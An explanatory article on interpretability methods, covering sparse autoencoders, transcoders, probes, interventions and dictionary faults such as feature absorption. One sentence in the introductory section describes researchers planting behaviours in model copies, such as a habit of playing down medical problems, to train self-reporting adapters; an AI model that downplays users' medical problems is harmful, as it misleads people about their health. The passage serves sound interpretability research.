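# Sparse autoencoders and trained model editors as outside tools for explaining neural networks

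## What does it mean to explain a neural network from outside?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody specifies how the network should do the task, and its developers usually do not know how it does it. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Some of its methods work from outside the network, which means that researchers train a second system, the *explainer*, to read or change the internal states of the network under study, the *target model*, and treat the explainer's output as an explanation. Explainers include sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an internal state as a sum of simpler parts, and trained editors, which are networks that output changes to another network.

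### From text to prediction

Most of this work concerns language models that use the transformer design, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design by following a single token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, through the model. In the unfinished sentence "Vienna is in", for example, the city's name ends in the token "nna". The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens. The layers between them, called multi-layer perceptrons, process each token's stream separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a token's whole path through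 the model as a series of vector additions. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at "in" into a probability for every possible next token, and "Austria" gets the highest.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B, the model that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied in *RAVEL*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream activation, so it computes about 131,000 numbers per token in the residual stream alone. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, but it is difficult to say what they mean.

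### Concepts as directions

A neuron, meaning one entry in a layer's list, usually stands for more than one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, do too. Researchers call such components polysemantic.

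The usual alternative treats a concept as a direction. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and according to the linear representation hypothesis that point is roughly a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + ρ₃(x)w₃ + …

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, each w is the direction of one concept, and each ρ(x) is the strength of that concept in the input. The vector at "nna" would be some amount of "city" plus some amount of "Austria" plus some amount of "German-speaking", plus many more terms. A *feature* is a direction that stands for one concept.

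A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model deals with far more concepts than that. The network probably stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it.

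*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) otherwise. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. This readout fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variation, or about 99% when p is 0.01, so rare features lose little by sharing a number. But the readout must be able to cut off negative values. A purely linear readout recovers half the variation, however rare the features are, so a feature that appears half missing with one method may be almost fully recoverable with another.

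The necessary overlap between directions shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues restate, implies that among 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must be at least 0.8 of a degree away from a right angle, which is very little. Among 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, some pair must be more than five degrees off. This rules out an estimate, repeated by Beckmann and Queloz, that 100,000 directions would fit in 100 dimensions at angles between 88 and 92 degrees.

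Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the counterexample of two perpendicular features in two dimensions, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions do not overlap.

### Present, used, or able to change the output

An explanation of why the model wrote "Austria" may identify what information is present in the activations, what the model uses to reach its answer, or what would change that answer.

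Researchers usually test for presence with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Suppose a probe can tell from the vector at "nna" that people in Vienna speak German. The vector may contain this information because it also has to work for sentences such as "People in Vienna speak". The probe's success doesn't show that the information helped to produce "Austria". Finding the country itself at "nna" wouldn't show this either, because attention may already have copied the country to the last token by the layer where the probe looks, in which case the copy still at "nna" would no longer affect the answer.

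*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probes can find information a model doesn't use and miss information it does. Huang and Chang trained an image model to count objects. In its final layers, probes could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object patches, but replacing the activations of one such patch changed the model's answer from 1 to 2.

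Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a cleaner case in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where the model has to close whichever bracket opened last. A probe's estimate of the nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. This shows that the model can do those versions without the directions at the place where the researchers deleted them. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 1.4 points. Sharma and colleagues write that the model encodes depth without using it for prediction, which is a little too strong, since their further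 tests indicate that the depth and distance directions help to compute where attention goes.

Researchers have long worried that a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring the damage, partly because probes also succeed on properties that a model's task never required. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same problem for a probe that separates true from false statements. Deleting features chosen partly by how they activate in practice flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as deleting the features closest to the probe's direction.

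Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. It must also be possible to alter the activation so that the model treats an input as having the property when it does not.

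### Interventions on one prompt

Getting past the question of presence takes an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an activation or a weight that someone makes in order to see how the output changes. The Vienna prompt comes from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, who use it to illustrate the most careful kind, the *interchange intervention*. The model first processes "I love Paris", and the experimenter records the activation at "Paris". Then the model processes "Vienna is in". At "nna", the experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country:

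new activation = h(Vienna) + Rᵀ(R h(Paris) − R h(Vienna))

The matrix R picks out a small set of directions, the candidate "country" part, and Rᵀ maps the result back into the full space. Everything outside those directions keeps its value for Vienna. If the model now answers "France", that is evidence that these directions encode the country and that the model uses them.

A country swap could give the right answer by turning Vienna into Paris entirely, so Huang and colleagues pair every such test with a second one. After the country swap, "People in Vienna speak" should still lead to "German". Their cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, and their isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. None of the five supervised methods they tried cleanly separated country from language in Llama 2 7B. *SAEBench* (2025) runs the same kind of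 test with a sparse autoencoder. It moves selected features from Tokyo to Paris, and the edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

Interchange interventions take their values from a real input because, as Huang and colleagues point out, most changes that one could make to an activation produce values that no input would ever cause. *Steering* lacks this safeguard. It adds a vector to activations to push the output towards a concept, for instance a "France" direction at "nna", made stronger until the answer changes. The best-known demonstration used a closely related method, in which researchers at Anthropic held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the system actively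 exploits the feature. The result is good evidence about what would change the output, but ordinary text by definition does not produce ten times the normal maximum, so a test at ordinary strength is needed to find out whether the feature has the same effect there.

An *adapter*, a small set of trainable parameters added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, changes the computation more permanently. Training an adapter until the model completes "Vienna is in" with "France" would reveal little about how the model used to arrive at "Austria". The more interesting use is to train an adapter so that the model answers questions about itself, such as which word in the prompt decided its answer.

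### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how convincing it sounds. "The model recalled that Vienna is the capital of Austria" would convince anyone who knows some geography, even if the model had only continued a phrase that is common in its training text. These readers are checking the explanation against what they know about Vienna, when they should be checking it against the network.

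Ayonrinde and Jaburi further divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. A printed table of cities and countries could give the same output as the model for every prompt like "Vienna is in" without matching any of its intermediate activations. They want explanations to be explanatorily faithful, so that interpretability doesn't become a collection of just-so stories. This standard assumes that the network contains an orderly procedure worth matching, and they concede that some networks only memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty shortcuts. They also accept that what counts as a good explanation depends on the precision its user needs. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree, relative to a set of inputs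 and a level of detail.

### From outside explainers to self-explanation

Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (February 2026) places trained explainers on an axis from *extrospective* to *introspective*. In extrospective methods, a term Li credits to the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, a separately trained system interprets the target model from outside. In introspective methods, the model or a lightly trained copy of it uses its own internals to explain itself. The copy of the essay on an MIT website is misdated 5 February 2024.

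Li puts three kinds of system at the outside end: SAEs, "trained model editors", and predictive concept decoders, which answer questions about a model in sentences. An SAE works directly on the target's activations, but it counts as outside because its architecture and training objective differ from the target's. Explainers further along share the target's architecture or even its starting weights, so they may already handle activations much as the target does. The method in *Introspection Adapters*, by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, is close to the inside end. The researchers plant known behaviours, such as a habit of playing down medical problems, in copies of a model and use these copies to train an adapter with which a model reports what it has learned to do. Position on the axis depends on privileged access, which is a model's ability to explain itself more accurately than another model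 could with the same data and resources.

The essay does not define "trained model editors", but a workable definition is a network trained to output changes to another model's weights or activations. HyperDAS fits this definition. Given the description "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts, its network selects the tokens "nna" and "Paris" and constructs the directions to swap. An editing formula may change the same weights, but it does not fit because people derive it mathematically and solve it for each new fact instead of training a network to edit. Distributed alignment search, which HyperDAS extends, does not fit either, because it learns one fixed set of directions for one concept and has no network that could produce a different set for another concept.

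Li also compares interpretability methods by scalability and faithfulness. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, scales easily, but the text may not reflect the model's computation. Tracing circuits by hand is faithful but too laborious for the largest models. Trained explainers fall between the two, and Li acknowledges that they give up some faithfulness for scale. Introspective methods rank above extrospective ones by definition, because Li calls a model introspective only if it explains itself better than an outside explainer of the same scale. Experiments must determine whether a given model meets that definition.

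## How does a sparse autoencoder turn activations into readable features?

If an activation is a weighted sum of overlapping concept directions, explaining it requires knowing those directions, and nobody has a list of them. An SAE is a small network that learns such a list from example activations. Training gives it a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and a way to write each of the target model's activations as a weighted sum of just a few of them. The training uses no labels, so each learned direction, or feature, is identified only by a number, and researchers have to work out afterwards what it stands for.

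### From an activation to a few features

Researchers first choose one place in the target model, run a lot of text through the model and record the activation at that place for every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recorded 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model whose multi-layer perceptron has 512 neurons. The target model's weights stay fixed throughout.

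The SAE itself has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, with one entry for each feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is active only if x lines up well enough with that feature's row of the matrix W_enc. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each entry by the feature's direction d and adds up the results:

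x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Training adjusts both layers to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + f₃(x)‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's version of it. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the active features, and λ sets its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They included the length of each direction, ‖d‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature's strength and lengthening its direction to match, without reducing the number of active features.

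The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than the activation has numbers can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, just as 512 equations can't determine 4,096 unknowns. The problem becomes solvable only if we assume that nearly all the unknowns are zero. Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms stronger than an SAE. They worried that a strong one might recover features that the target model itself can't use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own perceptron layers.

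Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and their sum recovered at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### A worked example

Take an activation with only two numbers, (3, 4), and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The activation has two simple codings:

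3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

Both codings reconstruct the activation exactly, so the first term of the loss is zero. Before multiplying by λ, the L1 penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for the first coding and 5 for the second. An equal mixture of the two has a penalty of 6, so training pushes the coding toward using only the third direction.

Suppose the first direction stands for bridges and the second for San Francisco. The third might then stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. The same activation can be explained with two concepts or with one, even though what the target model has done is identical in both cases. If the dictionary lacked the third direction, only the two-concept explanation would be available. The explanation therefore depends on the dictionary and the penalty as well as on the model.

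An SAE can combine two concepts into one feature even when the target model handles them separately, because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) mention that SAEs learn such spurious combinations in toy models, and they list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

A small dictionary also tends to leave out rare concepts, because a direction for something that seldom occurs in the text does little to lower the average loss. In Claude, Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to the principle that larger dictionaries recover progressively rarer features. Tests on two embedding models,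 which convert a text into a single vector, support the principle for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty increases with the strength of features as well as their number, so the SAE underestimates the strength of every feature it uses. Researchers call this shrinkage. In the example, if the third direction has strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength is 4.5 instead of 5, and the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6).

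What they want to limit is the number of active features, or L0. But a count makes a poor training signal, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves it where it was. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the penalty altogether. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature its own threshold, θ. Their function, JumpReLU, passes an entry unchanged if it is above θ and sets it to zero otherwise:

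loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The same small dictionary shows why a cut-off helps. Gao and colleagues start training with an encoder whose rows match the decoder's directions. Applied to (3, 4), such an encoder produces entries of 3, 4 and 5. A plain ReLU keeps all three because they are positive, and the decoder adds them up to (6, 8), twice the true activation. Lowering every entry by 4 before the ReLU removes the first two features but also shrinks the third from 5 to 1. TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 4.5 both keep only the third feature, at its full strength of 5, and reconstruct (3, 4) exactly. A ReLU encoder can learn better weights than these, but it always has to trade false alarms against shrinkage.

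JumpReLU still has to learn its thresholds from a count of active features. That count changes in steps for any single input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising a threshold a little switches the feature off only on the few inputs where it was barely active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from the values that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK with the same average number of active features, and people found the two methods' features about equally easy to interpret. In use, the main difference is that TopK allots the same number of features to every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary.

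None of these losses measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one feature at a time. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by assigning each one its own direction, but it would explain nothing.

### Dead features

Some features stop activating during training and never start again. If a feature's entry is below zero for every input, it has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no signal for improving it. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were dead, meaning that they didn't activate on any of 100 million examples. They had already reduced the number of dead features by periodically resetting them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

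The share of dead features grows with dictionary size. For Claude, it was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, by using the matched starting weights described above and an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

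### How features get names

Researchers name a feature by looking at text that activates it. For feature 31,164,353 in Claude's largest dictionary, essentially all the strongest examples refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones mention other bridges and tourist attractions. Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so language models do most of the naming.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the usual method for labelling features in 2023, applying it to single neurons. Researchers give a language model passages with the neuron's activation marked on each token, and the model writes a short description of what activates the neuron. A second step uses a *simulator*, also a language model, to predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description and the unmarked text. The description's score is the correlation between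 the predicted and true activations. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features but chose passages more strictly, sampling from the whole range of activations, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning in its strongest examples and several in its weaker ones. For each feature, Claude made 540 predictions, covering 60 passages of nine tokens. It predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. A human scorer who didn't know which were features and which were neurons also rated the features as more interpretable. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the scorer could not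 form a hypothesis about it.

A description that is too broad can still get a high correlation. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that is active on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored well. Suppose that such a feature is either on or off, and that the test passages contain 1,000 tokens, including 10 cases of "stop" that activate the feature and 30 that don't. A simulator that marks all 40 gets a correlation of 0.49. If the passages contain only the 10 cases that activate the feature, the correlation is 1. Since most words are rare in randomly chosen text, tests built from top examples and random passages tend towards the second case. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

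Newer tests take less compute and look for such errors more directly. EleutherAI, a research group, asks a language model whether a whole passage activates the feature, so it can test many more passages than it could by simulating activations token by token. McDougall and colleagues similarly mix passages that activate a feature with others that don't and have a model sort them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate around 1,000 activating passages for each of four features, from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). This measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, partly because unbiased examples of a concept are difficult to collect. As a basic check, they tried the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several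 languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one every time.

Labels let researchers survey a whole dictionary of features. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) arranges 16,384 labelled features from a Gemma model on a map and shows that a large share of them concern programming, which probably reflects the model's training text.

### Testing a label by changing the feature

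OpenAI acknowledged that a description of this kind covers only which inputs activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. Interventions measure that effect. They are also a fairly independent check on an SAE, because its training uses only the activations, not what happens later in the model.

The most thorough early test concerns a feature for Arabic script in the one-layer model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. To *ablate* the feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the activation as the model processed text, then let the model finish its computation. The model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and improved only at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use. The researchers also gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10"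 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model generated Arabic script.

Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on steering for Claude. One feature is active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so they labelled it "code error". When they held it at three times its maximum on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. The second result is more informative because just making the model talk about errors could not produce it.

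Another feature is active on functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function. Holding this feature at five times its maximum activation made Claude say that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 and explain that the function computes a sum. The feature also seems to influence answers at its normal activation levels, since it was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence on the answer when Claude worked through code that did add.

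### From one layer to whole model families

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) took its mathematics from sparse dictionary learning, which goes back to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s, and applied it to small models such as Pythia-70M. That paper and the one by Bricken and colleagues appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2023, when it was still unclear whether the method would work on large models. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 showed in May and June 2024 that it did, at least in the sense that training succeeded and produced many features with recognisable meanings.

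Claude and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers can't run their own experiments on them. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope (2024) provided SAEs for every layer of two open models. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes SAEs for the chat models. According to an automated summary by Endigest, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets visitors browse the largest model's safety-related features.

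Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models followed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides two dictionaries for every layer of seven models, 544 in all. Six are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and uses public text so that others can repeat the training.

| Dictionaries | Target models | Location | Features in each |
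|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Perceptron layer | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle of the model | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Five Gemma 3 models | Every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen models | Every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |

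The largest single dictionary here is still the one from 2024. Later releases have expanded coverage instead, though even Gemma Scope 2 has million-feature dictionaries for only four layers of each model. The size of the target model no longer seems to be the obstacle. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company collected 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open trillion-parameter model, and steered the model mid-reasoning.

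### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes the model's state at one place, but not how a layer turns one state into the next. The layer's computation is hard to recover by comparing features before and after it, because the path between them runs through many neurons and the effect of one feature on another changes with the input. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a "Polish surname" feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it.

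A *transcoder* has the same architecture as an SAE but a different task. It receives the input of a perceptron layer and has to predict the layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + …)

It thus imitates the layer's computation with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that this makes the links between features simple to calculate. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token, is

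(strength of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder row)

If the earlier feature has a strength of 5 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and the later one reads along (1, 0), the contribution is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Only the strength depends on the input. The 0.6 comes from the trained weights and is the same for every sentence, so it describes the model's general behaviour. The same calculation works on the vectors that the model looks up for each token. In GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature whose highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and could identify it as a feature for mostly Polish surnames without running any text. Researchers can follow the strongest links backwards from layer to layer to assemble a *circuit*, the set of features and connections responsible for a particular behaviour.

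In a blind test on 50 random features of each kind, the researchers could interpret 41 from a transcoder and 38 from an SAE, so the transcoder's features were at least as readable. But a circuit found with a transcoder is part of the transcoder's imitation of the target model, and it describes the target model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Several extensions try to bring them closer together. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, which leaves the sparse features free to represent the rest of the computation. A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's perceptron and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders need fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of influence on an answer. Single-layer transcoders are still used, for example in *Latent Planning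 Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces circuits with transcoders of 163,840 features each. None of these transcoders replace attention. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) builds additional transcoders for attention to try to replace every component of GPT-2.

Researchers disagree about whether a separate dictionary is needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could have read them directly from the layer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons that led the field to SAEs.

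## Do the features match what the model computes?

Suppose someone says that Claude mentioned San Francisco because its Golden Gate Bridge feature was active. This explanation can fail in three ways. The dictionary may divide the activation in a way that has little to do with the model. The label may incorrectly describe when the feature is active. Even if both are right, the feature may have played no part in producing the sentence. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

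### What the reconstruction leaves out

The plainest test of a dictionary is to put the SAE's reconstruction into the target model in place of the real activation and see how much worse the predictions get. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A cheaper measure looks only at the activations:

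fraction of variance explained = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. The score can vary a lot within one model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports scores between 0.82 and 0.93 for layers 2 to 7 of Qwen3-1.7B, and between 0.97 and 0.99 for layers 20 to 24. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities with and without the substitution and also finds that reconstructions are more faithful in later layers. This may be partly because an error late in the model has fewer layers in which to grow.

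In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector, which is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A linear function of the original activation accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variation, depending on the SAE. In most layers, a similar function accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size.

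A predictable error is fairly encouraging because a larger dictionary might remove it. Suppose a dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 4). A linear function of the activation can recover this error perfectly, and a larger dictionary could remove it by learning the missing direction, (0, 1).

The unpredictable part is more worrying. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew when the number of active features was fixed. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it poorly, and their features were harder to interpret. It also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains few undiscovered features, in which case larger dictionaries won't remove it.

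An earlier concern about reconstruction errors is mostly resolved. As Engels and colleagues recount, a researcher had found that these errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size. Others later found that this gap disappears if the random change points in the direction from one real activation to another.

Researchers have tried two kinds of fix. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and searched harder for the best feature strengths, which barely reduced the unpredictable error. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers helped more. The other approach, end-to-end training, changes what the SAE learns. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains the SAE to keep the target model's output probabilities the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. These SAEs preserved more of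 GPT-2's performance with fewer active features. But an SAE trained only to preserve the output may change how later layers compute it, so the researchers also trained a version that has to reproduce the later layers' activations.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary. Splitting is often harmless. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with separate features for tokens that start with "l" and tokens that start with "L", which is easy enough to work with.

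They also found a worse problem, which they named *feature absorption*. Imagine a model with a direction for "begins with S" and a perpendicular direction for "snake", both of length 1. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "sun" is (1, 0) and the activation for "snake" is (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has the same two directions as the model and needs both of them for "snake":

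1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1)

But the SAE can tilt its "snake" direction so that it includes the initial S, and then use that direction alone:

1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (1, 1)

The merger leaves the reconstruction as good as before, because "snake" always begins with S. It also lowers the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ and the number of active features from two to one, so training favors it under either penalty. The encoder only needs to give the "begins with S" feature the row (1, −1), which produces 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake". The resulting feature looks like a detector for words that begin with S, but it doesn't activate on "snake".

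Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy model with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only with another, it merged the two as described above.

They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in an SAE for layer 3 seemed to stand for "begins with S". It was active on most such tokens, but on "short" a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "begins with S" direction as the first feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the "begins with S" component from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

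Absorption is a fault in the dictionary that can easily lead to a false causal claim. Someone who ablates the "begins with S" feature on "short" will see no effect, because the feature is already at zero, and may conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their count is too low because it includes only cases where the expected features are completely off and a single other feature takes over.

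*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for a merger in the other direction, where a general "fruit" feature survives and "apple", "banana" and "pear" disappear into it. If k of the specific concepts are active and each adds a distinctive part of length α, leaving those parts out costs kα² in reconstruction error and saves k − 1 active features. Merging is therefore cheaper once the sparsity weight λ exceeds

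λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. A dictionary can lose its specific features this way even when the model represents them separately.

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests several dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. If "begins with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "snake" is only in a larger one, the smallest can't rely on "snake" to supply the S, so "begins with S" has to stay active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that this prevents absorption in a toy model where absorption occurs with an ordinary SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also had much less absorption and splitting than other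 designs on Gemma 2 2B, with competitive reconstruction. They take more computation to train, and the method doesn't ensure that a second training run will find the same features.

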